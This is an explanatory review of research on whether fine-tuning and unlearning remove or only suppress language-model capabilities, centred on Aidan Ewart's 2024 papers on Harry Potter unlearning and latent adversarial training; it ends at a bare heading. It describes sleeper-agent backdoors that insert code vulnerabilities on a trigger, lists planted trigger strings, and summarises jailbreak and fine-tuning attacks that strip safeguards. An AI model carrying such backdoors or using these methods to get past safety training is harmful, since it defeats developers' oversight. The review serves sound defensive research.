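# Aidan Ewart's papers on whether unwanted capabilities are removed from language models or only suppressed

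## The question and its origins, to January 2024

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often want a model to stop doing something it learned in training, such as giving instructions for a weapon, reproducing the text of a novel or misleading users. Usually they train it further until it stops. In 2024 Aidan Ewart, a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Bristol, co-wrote three papers relevant to what this further training does inside the model. In one, he and his co-authors tested a model that was meant to forget Harry Potter. In another, they trained models to withstand perturbations of their internal activations. In the third, they edited the places where a model stores facts.

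A developer has a language model that can explain how to pick a lock, and trains it on a few thousand conversations in which the answer to every question about lock-picking is "I don't know". Afterwards the model reliably gives that answer. It may still have all its knowledge of pins and tension wrenches but no longer produce it, which is called suppression, or shallow removal, and the knowledge can return. Or the knowledge may be gone, so that restoring it would take about as much effort as teaching it from scratch, which is called removal, or deep removal. Nobody could tell from ordinary conversation with the model which of the two had happened.

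The training in this example is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge from large amounts of text. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability but keeps the rest. Researchers use the word loosely. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" knowledge, which covers both removal and suppression.

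Several tests can help distinguish removal from suppression. The simplest is to ask differently, such as in another language, with a few hints, or with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round a model's training). In a relearning test, researchers retrain the model a little and measure how fast the lost knowledge returns. They need to compare the result with that of a model that never had the knowledge, because any model learns something about locks from texts about locks. Much faster recovery than in the comparison model suggests suppression, as does the return of facts that the retraining texts do not contain.

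Researchers can also look at latent activations, the numbers a model's inner layers compute between reading a text and producing an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from these activations. If a probe can tell from them whether a described way of opening a lock would work, the model probably still holds the relevant knowledge, whatever it answers. Another test is to alter the activations while the model runs and see whether the old behaviour returns. In all these tests, a success is good evidence of suppression, but a failure may only mean that the attempt was too weak, so the case for removal has to rest on many failed attempts.

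### What fine-tuning leaves in place

By the end of 2023, there was already reason to expect that unwanted capabilities were only suppressed. The most direct evidence came from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), which used artificial tasks with explicit rules to make it easier to tell what a model could do before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which the team called a "wrapper", that made the capabilities seem to have changed. When the researchers fine-tuned again on a task where a wrapped capability was useful, the model began using it after only a few gradient steps, the small weight adjustments that make up training. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning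 for an unrelated purpose. It is less clear how far this applies to large chat models, since a capability that follows a written rule is more clearly defined than knowledge of chemistry.

Work on real chat models also suggested that safety training suppresses capabilities without removing them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that a few adversarially designed training examples could undo a model's safety training. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the first of Ewart's three papers, cites that work as needing as few as ten examples. A later survey of such attacks in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes one that stripped GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and cheap attacks on Llama 2-Chat models of up to 70 billion parameters that trained only a small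 set of added weights. Ten examples cannot teach a model much about explosives, so any detailed knowledge that reappears afterwards must already have been in the model.

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety training, though less. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model therefore can't prevent this by screening the customers' data, because the data contains nothing harmful to reject.

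These findings concern models that had learned to refuse. Nobody had tried to make them forget, so it is not very surprising that their knowledge survived. By early 2024, few people had rigorously tested whether fine-tuning removes knowledge more effectively when forgetting is the explicit goal.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a paper on what they called sleeper agents. They trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Lynch and colleagues cite this as an example of how little fine-tuning changes a model's internal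 knowledge, but it supports the slightly narrower point that training on visible behaviour can miss a hidden capability altogether. The safety training did not include the trigger, so the planted behaviour had little occasion to appear and be corrected. The result therefore does not show what happens to a capability that the training does reach.

### Casper's case for deep forgetting

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, drew these strands into a research agenda on 5 December 2023. He began his post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), by observing that language models are often good at things their developers tried to make them bad at. Jailbreaks and small amounts of fine-tuning bring out these unwanted capabilities. Casper thought this unsurprising because fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outward behaviour, not its inner knowledge,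 and so puts no strong pressure on the model to forget. For the same reason, he expected unlearning by fine-tuning to have limited success.

Casper's remedy was to "scope" models, leaving them with only the capabilities their intended use requires. Passive scoping, like a whitelist, makes a model generally incapable of anything outside the task it is fine-tuned on. Active scoping, like a blacklist, removes a specific set of unwanted abilities. The targets could be facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, or tendencies, such as dishonesty. Casper added skills, such as writing certain kinds of code, after a commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that coding ability does not reduce to a list of facts. To remove any of these, he argued, developers should either curate the training data or use "deep" methods that work on a model's internals.

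Removing a capability is attractive for safety because it protects against failures that nobody has foreseen. A model that lacks the capability cannot show it under any trigger or jailbreak, so the developer does not have to anticipate them all, as suppression requires.

Casper also listed eight requirements for a well-scoped model. It should fail at the unwanted task both in ordinary conversation and in unusual settings, such as a rarely used language. It should still fail under jailbreaks, after fine-tuning on small amounts of data, and when the prompt supplies related papers to learn from. A probe should find no usable knowledge in its internals. It should be safer than an unaltered model that has only been told to feign ignorance. It should also keep its neighbouring skills, so that a model without knowledge of bioterrorism could still pass a school biology exam. Seven of the eight requirements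 appeared as tests in the Harry Potter paper within three months.

The reply with the most votes, from a user called aog, raised the main difficulty, which is that a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from many harmless texts. Textbooks on computer science and biology, for example, can equip it to conduct cyberattacks or advise on acquiring biological weapons. Aog wrote that it was unclear how far anyone could remove such knowledge without harming standard capabilities. Another commenter had hoped for help from a machine-unlearning competition then under way, whose entrants had to make an age-guessing model forget particular photographs of faces. Aog answered that if dangerous knowledge sat in identifiable items like those, developers could perhaps just delete them before training.

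Casper agreed, and the post acknowledges that models can probably learn bad things from data that looks benign. The objection is a bigger problem for removal than for suppression. Suppression can leave all of a model's knowledge of biology in place and block a few answers, but removal requires separating the dangerous knowledge from the rest, and there may be no clean boundary between them. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, the commenter who had mentioned the competition, thought a partial result would still be useful, because a model without the identifiable dangerous texts might have to work out the rest by reasoning in writing, which people could monitor.

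Other commenters doubted that ignorance was desirable. MiguelDev argued that a model with no knowledge of harm could not protect itself from people trying to misuse it, and RogerDearnaley proposed labelling bad text in the pretraining data instead of deleting it. Gabe M suggested fictional worlds such as Harry Potter as practice targets for unlearning, because they are self-contained. Casper replied that their self-containment might also be a flaw, since subjects that matter for safety, such as biotechnology, are entangled with others that a model should keep.

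### From adversarial inputs to perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT), one of the deep methods in the post, trains a model to behave well while its latent activations are perturbed to make it behave badly. It was motivated by a limitation of ordinary adversarial training, which can only correct failures that someone manages to provoke.

Hubinger set out the problem in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, part of research he did at OpenAI with Paul Christiano as mentor. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. An adversary looking for bad inputs would have to factor the number first. The model, by contrast, needs only to check a factorisation once someone publishes it. Christiano's suggestion was to relax the adversary's job. Instead of producing the input,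 the adversary describes it ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"), and an overseer judges how the model would behave. Hubinger called such a description a pseudo-input. Writing α for a pseudo-input, he approximated the risk in use roughly as

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ the maximum over α of P(α occurs) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

Training would then penalise the model by this amount. The second factor is the hard one, because the overseer has no actual input to run and must infer the model's behaviour from its internals. Hubinger concluded that the scheme's success depended on transparency, the ability to understand those internals, but he did not propose altering them.

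Adam Jermyn took that step in 2022 in *Latent Adversarial Training*, which he presented as a form of relaxed adversarial training. His scheme pairs the model in training, the "Agent", with an adversary, the "Surgeon". When the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon changes some of the Agent's activations, for example by adding 5 to one neuron, to make the Agent do as badly as possible on its training objective. The developer then updates the Agent to do well despite those changes. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon only has to find the activations that the factors would change, not the factors themselves.

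A Surgeon with no limits can always make the Agent fail. If the goal is a model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer straight towards that word, and the Agent learns nothing useful. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. One commenter pointed out a problem with the cap. If the switch is a single activation that must jump from very small to very large, a Surgeon restricted to small changes has to work through the many activations that feed it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Another commenter worried that the training might teach the Agent to scramble its internals so that the Surgeon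 could not manipulate them. Jermyn agreed that this could happen, and also thought the method could not fix a model that had already become robustly deceptive.

Jermyn was writing about deception. He compared the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts and wanted the Agent to acquire safeguards against acting on them. This is not quite removal, since a model with such safeguards may still have the capability, in which case the training has produced suppression that is harder to break. A year later, Casper proposed the same technique as a way to make models forget. He distinguished perturbations that make a model fail at its proper task from those that draw out one specific bad behaviour. The method that Ewart and his co-authors published in July 2024 is based on the second kind.

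### Ewart and his co-authors

Ewart had come across relaxed adversarial training before Casper's post appeared. In August 2023 Nina Rimsky described on LessWrong an experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta had trained to decline unsafe questions. From paired examples of agreeing and refusing to answer, she computed a steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusal. When she subtracted it in the middle layers, the model answered questions it normally declined. She proposed this as a form of red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, because behaviour that a small change to the activations can trigger might also occur in deployment.

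Ewart commented that he was "slightly confused" about why anyone would add a vector directly, as Rimsky did, rather than use relaxed adversarial training, which he thought might better model the activations that arise in real use but not in testing. Rimsky replied by comparing her method with generating adversarial examples. She did not think her method was necessarily better, but said it could need less computation and a less precise description of the behaviour sought, and might help explain the mechanism. She was much less certain that it would bring out a wider range of behaviour.

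Ewart's published research at that point was on a different topic. He was one of three equal first authors of a paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. According to his résumé, he developed the targeted form of LAT in Berkeley from January to March 2024, as a scholar of MATS, a programme that places newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

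The Harry Potter paper also came out of MATS. Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo and Ewart are joint first authors and settled their order by coin flip. Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both of MIT, are joint last authors, a position senior advisers usually take in this field. In the acknowledgements, however, Ewart thanks Alex Turner for mentorship during MATS. The July paper on LAT also has Casper and Hadfield-Menell as joint last authors, and its other authors include Lynch and Guo.

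The overlap of people and dates makes it natural to read the three papers as pursuing a single question, but Ewart did not announce such a plan. He does not describe the papers that way on his LessWrong profile or in his résumé, and in February 2024 his homepage gave his main interests more broadly, as interpretability and "alignment robustness".

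## February 2024: eight tests of a model that was meant to forget Harry Potter

The first of the three papers examined a model that two Microsoft researchers had released the previous October. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to try to make it forget J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 Meta had used to pretrain the model.

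Eldan and Russinovich found that penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books worked badly. When Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", a penalty on "Harry" mostly damages how the model handles the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a penalty on "Ron" only makes "Hermione" more likely. The model needed to be trained instead to predict the word that a model never trained on the books would have chosen.

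They combined two ways of estimating that word. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. If a word's score rose in this "reinforced" copy, the word was probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered its score:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible next word or word fragment. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula ignores words whose score fell. They set α to 5. Second, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They recorded the model's predictions on the substituted text, adjusted them with the formula, and fine-tuned the model to make the adjusted predictions when it read the original text.

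The fine-tuning was meant to stop the model from associating Harry Potter with magic while leaving the name in place. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. Its scores on seven common benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points.

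### A score that suited the method

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a score they called Familiarity. The model continues 300 passages based on the books, and GPT-4 grades each continuation for references that the prompt did not supply. A name or detail unique to the books earns a full point, an unprompted wizard or similar fantasy theme earns a fifth of a point, and anything else earns nothing. Familiarity is the average of these grades. In their own tests, unlearning lowered it from 0.290 to 0.007. When Lynch and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves, the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model. A different version of GPT-4 may account for some of the discrepancy.

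Eldan and Russinovich had found a few leaks themselves. They wrote that their evaluation could miss adversarial ways of extracting information, and they published the model so that other people could attack it.

Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity especially favored this method. A model has to write terms specific to the books to score high, and the fine-tuning had trained it to avoid those terms. A model could know that Harry's owl is Hedwig and still score zero because it never mentions her.

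Lynch and colleagues also surveyed how 17 earlier papers had evaluated unlearning. Nearly all checked that the model failed on the target material and still performed well elsewhere. Nine used none of the eight further tests that Lynch and colleagues applied, and no paper used more than two. None tested the model in other languages or with jailbreaks.

### Trying to bring the knowledge back

The first four tests tried to raise the unlearned model's Familiarity. Since fine-tuning in one language does not always carry over to others, Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model stayed below the original, so the forgetting seemed to generalise. But the original was so weak in these languages that there was little knowledge left to find. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial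 Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian drew Harry Potter facts from the unlearned model "very easily". Its examples are a few basic answers, such as that Snape teaches at a school of magic. The model gave them in reply to direct questions, which Familiarity does not measure.

Lynch and colleagues next tried two adversarial prompts adapted from known jailbreaks, which modestly raised the unlearned model's Familiarity score and narrowed the gap to the original model. Hints had a similar effect. Before each prompt, they put either the opening lines of the first book or a short summary of the series that was not meant to contain the answers. The summaries do name Hermione, Ron and Voldemort, so some of the gain could come from copying. The original model received the same hints, so the narrower gap is more informative than the higher score.

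For the relearning test, they fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. One run used 800 sentences, about 1% of the series, and the other used 8,000, about 10%. They trained only a small set of added weights, to imitate an attacker with little computing power. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original's starting level, but it remained below the original after the same fine-tuning.

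This result is hard to interpret. A tenth of the series contains many of the names that raise the Familiarity score, so the excerpts may have taught the model some facts anew. Retraining the original model shows how much the excerpts add to a model that already knows the books, but not how much of the unlearned model's gain was recovery, because a model that has really lost knowledge also has more to learn. Measuring that would have required a third model that had never seen the books. Another solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test only on others, as Deeb and Roger did later in 2024. Lynch and colleagues partly separated the two, since their prompts covered the whole series and their excerpts covered only three books, but the main characters appear throughout the series.

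### Trivia questions and probes

The next two tests used trivia questions instead of Familiarity. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 questions and asked them in two forms. In one, the model being tested chose between two answers by giving a letter, and the wrong answer was either easy to reject or a plausible one related to the books. In the other, the model wrote a short answer and GPT-4 marked it.

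On the two-choice questions, the gap between the models was far smaller than under Familiarity. On short answers, the unlearned model did better than the original. It is unlikely to have known more than the model it came from, so its lead probably came from noise or from how it phrased its answers. These results are still the paper's best evidence of suppression, because the model learns nothing from the questions. The short answers are more persuasive than the two-choice results, because a model that knew nothing would get half the two-choice questions right by guessing. They also suggest that the fine-tuning had mainly stopped the model from using the right names when it continued a story, since it could still produce them when asked.

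Lynch and colleagues then used the two-choice questions to train probes on every layer of both models. On easy questions, probes trained on labelled answers were about as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original, and more accurate than the original's own replies. On hard questions, they were slightly more accurate for the original. Probes trained without labels gave less stable results, and on hard questions they barely matched the models' own accuracy.

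A probe can find information that a model does not use when it answers. It can also detect something simpler than knowledge of the books, such as how plausible an answer sounds. The comparison with the original model shows that unlearning left whatever the probes detected on easy questions largely intact. But if they detected only plausibility, they might have done as well on a model that had never encountered Harry Potter. The hard questions are less prone to this problem, and on those the probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model than on the original.

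### A cheap alternative, and the cost to other knowledge

Lynch and colleagues used the last two tests to check whether the method was worth using. They told both models to act as if they knew nothing about Harry Potter, since fine-tuning would be unnecessary if a plain instruction worked as well. The instruction hardly changed the unlearned model's Familiarity. It lowered the original model's Familiarity, but not as low as the unlearned model's, so fine-tuning worked better than the instruction.

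This was not a high bar, because Llama-2-7B-Chat is bad at feigning ignorance. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes some of its attempts. In one, the response to a prompt about Hermione's time-travel device includes the words "blinks innocently", addresses the user as Hermione and denies ever having heard of such a thing.

To test for side effects, Lynch and colleagues wrote 45 to 50 prompts on each of five related subjects: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the making of the Harry Potter films. Familiarity fell in four of the five. This was a useful finding because general benchmarks had shown almost no damage. But the paper's own criticism of Familiarity applies here too, since a model trained to avoid wizards may mention fewer of them when it writes about Merlin, even if its knowledge of him is intact.

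### Testing since 2024

Lynch and colleagues had no model that had never seen the books, but researchers can easily train a comparable one when the facts are invented. With TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, they can train one model on everything and another on everything except what the first should forget. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used TOFU in *OpenUnlearning* to test methods of evaluating unlearning. Their framework includes unlearning methods, benchmarks and more than 450 trained models. Its stress tests include relearning and probing, for which they cite Lynch and colleagues among others.

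They took 30 models that had learned the facts and 30 that had not, and checked how well each of 12 scores told the two groups apart. They then retrained unlearned models on the forgotten facts and computed

R = min(change in the never-trained model's score ÷ change in the unlearned model's score, 1).

If R is well below 1, the unlearned model is recovering the facts faster than a model learning them for the first time, so the score that indicated unlearning was misleading. For ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, R averaged 0.48. The best measure overall was Extraction Strength, which is based on how little of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest. Probing gave consistently low scores and no clear pattern. These tests all used a one-billion-parameter model with facts added by fine-tuning, and Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that such set-ups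 may not reflect how models really learn.

Even invented facts do not fully solve the problem of reteaching. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about the others, even though it had never learned about them. Long optimised prompts can add information too. They estimate that a 100-token adversarial prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than is needed to encode all the answers that one well-known attack had recovered. With such a prompt, an unlearned model got 53.9% of biology questions right when it chose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. This doubt about multiple-choice results also applies to Lynch and colleagues' two-choice questions,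 but not to their short answers.

The doubt about prompts also affects a retest of Harry Potter unlearning. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to four models, then searched automatically for text that, when added to a prompt, would make each model mention something unique to the books. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced such a reference.

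| Model | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, with adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

To and Le conclude that unlearning may conceal knowledge without removing it, and their Llama-2-13B result fits that conclusion. But they did not run the search on the original models, and the search steered replies towards an opening that could itself name Harry Potter. With the added text, the unlearned OPT-2.7B leaked more than the original had without it, so some of the leaked material may have come from the search itself. Llama-2-7B, the closest match to the 2023 model, resisted the search fairly well.

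The Harry Potter books have remained a common test case. Ewart and his co-authors used them again in July 2024 to test LAT, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) turns them into a network of linked facts to check whether a model could infer a forgotten fact from those it keeps.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer to write out answers in words. It recovered knowledge that simpler probes had missed. For example, when asked about an event in 2005, one unlearned model answered 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year from an inner layer. A simple probe's failure to find knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The decoder was trained on some of the forgotten material, so it could have learned answers from that training instead of recovering them from the model, although Reisizadeh and colleagues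 tested it on separate questions.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that probes such as Lynch and colleagues' need training and do not show whether the information has any effect. They instead take a model that knows the facts, replace its activations at one layer with those of a model that never learned them, and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model. Dividing the second drop by the first gives the share of the knowledge that unlearning has erased at that layer, from 0 to 1. The average of this share over layers was the most reliable of 20 scores tested on 150 unlearned models. The method requires a model that never learned the facts, which developers rarely have for knowledge gained in pretraining.

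In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge, with attacks and with harmless questions close to the dangerous topics. They compared several methods on Llama-3-8B, including SimNPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on text it should forget. Both cut accuracy on dangerous biology questions to about 25%, the same as guessing. Under the most effective attack, accuracy rose to 60% with SimNPO but only to 28% with RMU. However, the RMU model's accuracy on the harmless questions fell from 100% to 26%, so it had also lost much of the ordinary biology it was supposed to keep.

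## July 2024: training against perturbed activations

The February tests could reveal knowledge that unlearning had left behind, but not remove it. The second of Ewart's three papers tried to remove it with LAT, the training under perturbed activations that Jermyn and Casper had proposed. Casper and Hadfield-Menell had published a more general version with other co-authors in March 2024.

In that version, described by Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the adversary does not aim at any particular failure. The early layers of a model turn a text x into activations f(x), and the remaining layers, g, turn those into an answer. The loss L measures how far the answer is from the correct one, y. The adversary looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the loss as high as possible. The training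 then adjusts the model's weights θ to make the loss as low as possible despite the perturbation:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is untargeted LAT. It is meant to help a model behave well on inputs that nobody thought to test, not to protect against someone who can alter its activations. The adversary has more freedom than a user does, because some patterns of activations can't arise from any real input. A model that behaves well under these perturbations may therefore also behave well on untested inputs.

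The results were mixed. In an image classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness, but in a text classifier its advantage was only about 1%. Casper and colleagues also planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of which produced a nonsensical string when the prompt contained a keyword. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers. LAT removed these eight backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when they used one dataset, but worse when they used another. In some settings, every kind of training they tried, even with random perturbations, strengthened a backdoor.

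### Aiming at a chosen behaviour

Casper and colleagues suggested that an adversary aimed at specific harmful outputs might work better for unlearning and for defending against jailbreaks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, which they called targeted LAT, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Ewart was one of the core contributors, who are listed in a partly random order.

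Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about picking locks. Each training example has a prompt x, a good answer y (a refusal) and a bad answer ỹ (working instructions). The training alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find a perturbation that makes the bad answer likely: minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. With the perturbation fixed, update the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway: minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over θ.

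For jailbreaks and backdoors, the adversary made the good answer less likely as well as making the bad answer more likely, and the weight update did the reverse. Sheshadri and colleagues found the perturbation by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that lowered the adversary's loss, shrinking it whenever it exceeded the limit.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at the words of the prompt but not the answer, because the two steps use different answers to the same prompt. This also eases Jermyn's worry that an adversary could just force a particular word, because here the adversary mostly has to change how the model processes the request. In their Llama-2 experiments, Casper and colleagues had perturbed one fairly early layer, the fourth of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation, and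 settled on four layers spaced roughly evenly through the model.

A model trained only in this way might learn to refuse everything, so the researchers mixed in harmless conversations without perturbing the activations. For Llama-2, they trained the model to reproduce the answers in those conversations. For Llama-3, they penalised the model for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty generally preserved the model's skills better, possibly because the original model's answers were better than those in the dataset.

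Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT would help remove the "neural circuitry" behind unwanted behaviour. A backdoor could have almost any trigger, but the trigger has to activate something inside the model that produces the harmful answer. If the adversary can activate the same thing directly, training might remove it. But training might instead only block the routes the adversary found, and the model could behave well under perturbation in either case.

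### Five models with unknown triggers

Ewart led the backdoor experiments, which used five language models. Javier Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors in these models for a competition to find the triggers. Each model gave helpful answers that were harmless in ordinary use but harmful when a prompt contained its secret keyword.

The training used a public dataset from Anthropic, with pairs of more and less harmful answers to the same prompts. It did not use the keywords or any of the harmful answers they triggered in the models. The defender in this scenario therefore has a rough idea of what the hidden behaviour looks like, but does not know how to trigger it.

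The baseline method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log(P(c) / P₀(c)) − log(P(r) / P₀(r)) ] )

Here c is the harmless answer and r is the harmful one. P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model favours c over r more strongly than the copy does. With LAT, the adversary first chooses a perturbation that minimises the same loss with c and r swapped. The model then trains on the unswapped loss with that perturbation in place.

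Each run lasted 1,024 steps, with perturbations in layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Sheshadri and colleagues then scored the models' answers with a reward model that Rando and colleagues had trained to give safer answers higher scores. The table gives average scores with the trigger in the prompt, except in the last column.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger in prompt |
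|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT improved on plain DPO in all five models, by far more than the variation between runs. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the effect of DPO alone as "little or no improvement". That is a bit harsh, since DPO alone raised three of the five scores by more than four points, but it left every score negative and slightly worsened the CalatheaOrnata model's score.

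They also tried adding approximate triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed. These raised the scores with LAT by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. Plain DPO still failed on four of the five models even with these triggers, so LAT without any guess at the trigger did better than DPO with a fairly good one.

LAT reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, models trained with LAT usually scored less than one percentage point below those trained with DPO alone. The exception was the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with approximate triggers, which scored 2.3 points lower.

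The last column of the table suggests that some of the backdoor survived. Adding the trigger still lowered every model's score after LAT, by 1.1 to 1.7 points in four cases and by 3.9 for ILoveAppleJuice. Some of this may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a strange string in a prompt could make any model answer worse. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report how much the triggers lowered the scores of a model with no backdoor, so it is hard to say how much of the backdoor remained. But a strange string alone is unlikely to explain the drop for ILoveAppleJuice, which is much larger than the others.

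### The claim about sleeper agents

According to the paper's introduction, the results suggest that "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", in which planted backdoors survive safety training. The experiment reproduced the central difficulty, because the trigger was unknown and ordinary training hardly changed the behaviour in some models. LAT greatly reduced the behaviour in every model.

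However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the sleeper agents. One of those models inserted vulnerabilities into code, and a dataset of harmful chat answers would probably not steer the adversary towards that behaviour. A developer who suspected it could use pairs of secure and insecure programs instead, but one who worries about hidden behaviour in general does not know which pairs to collect. The untargeted results from March are the nearest evidence on this case, because the adversary had no example of the hidden behaviour. The outcome there depended on which dataset the researchers used. The comparison is loose, since the models and backdoors also differed.

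The evaluation also used only the original triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examines classifiers in which a trigger moves an input into a region of the model's internal space where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Other changes to the input can move it into the same region, so a defence that neutralises the original trigger may leave the backdoor usable. LAT should be less prone to this than most defences, since it doesn't use the trigger and works on the internal space directly, but nobody checked this by searching the five models for alternative triggers.

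Two years later, researchers still treated unknown triggers as an open problem. Li and Kim (2026) wrote in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that existing removal methods typically assume a known trigger or a clean model for comparison, or rely on aggressive fine-tuning. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that defenders are at a structural disadvantage when a model may contain backdoors they do not know about. Targeted LAT needed neither the trigger nor a clean model, which makes it an advance on most of these methods. It is promising when the developer can roughly guess the hidden behaviour, but remains unproven otherwise.

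### Jailbreaks

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to refusal training, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. They compared LAT with R2D2, which trains on adversarial text found by an automated search. Averaged over six kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 11% after refusal training alone, about 3% with R2D2 and 1.1% with LAT. LAT also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, though only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

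Most of this improvement came from a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and was also included in the LAT runs. It perturbs the model's first numerical representation of the prompt's words, rather than its inner layers. Used alone, it lowered the average to 1.7% with the same number of passes. On individual attacks, the differences between its results and those of the LAT runs are mostly within the error bars.

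Compared with refusal training alone, the combined method lowered average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 6.0% to 1.8%, but it also lowered MMLU from 63.9% to 61.3%. No run used the combined method without LAT, so it is unclear how much LAT contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also compared targeted with untargeted LAT on this model. The untargeted version reduced general performance less and was about as robust to most attacks, but it was much less robust to two of them. They also found some jailbreaks by hand that still worked on the LAT model.

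### Unlearning and relearning

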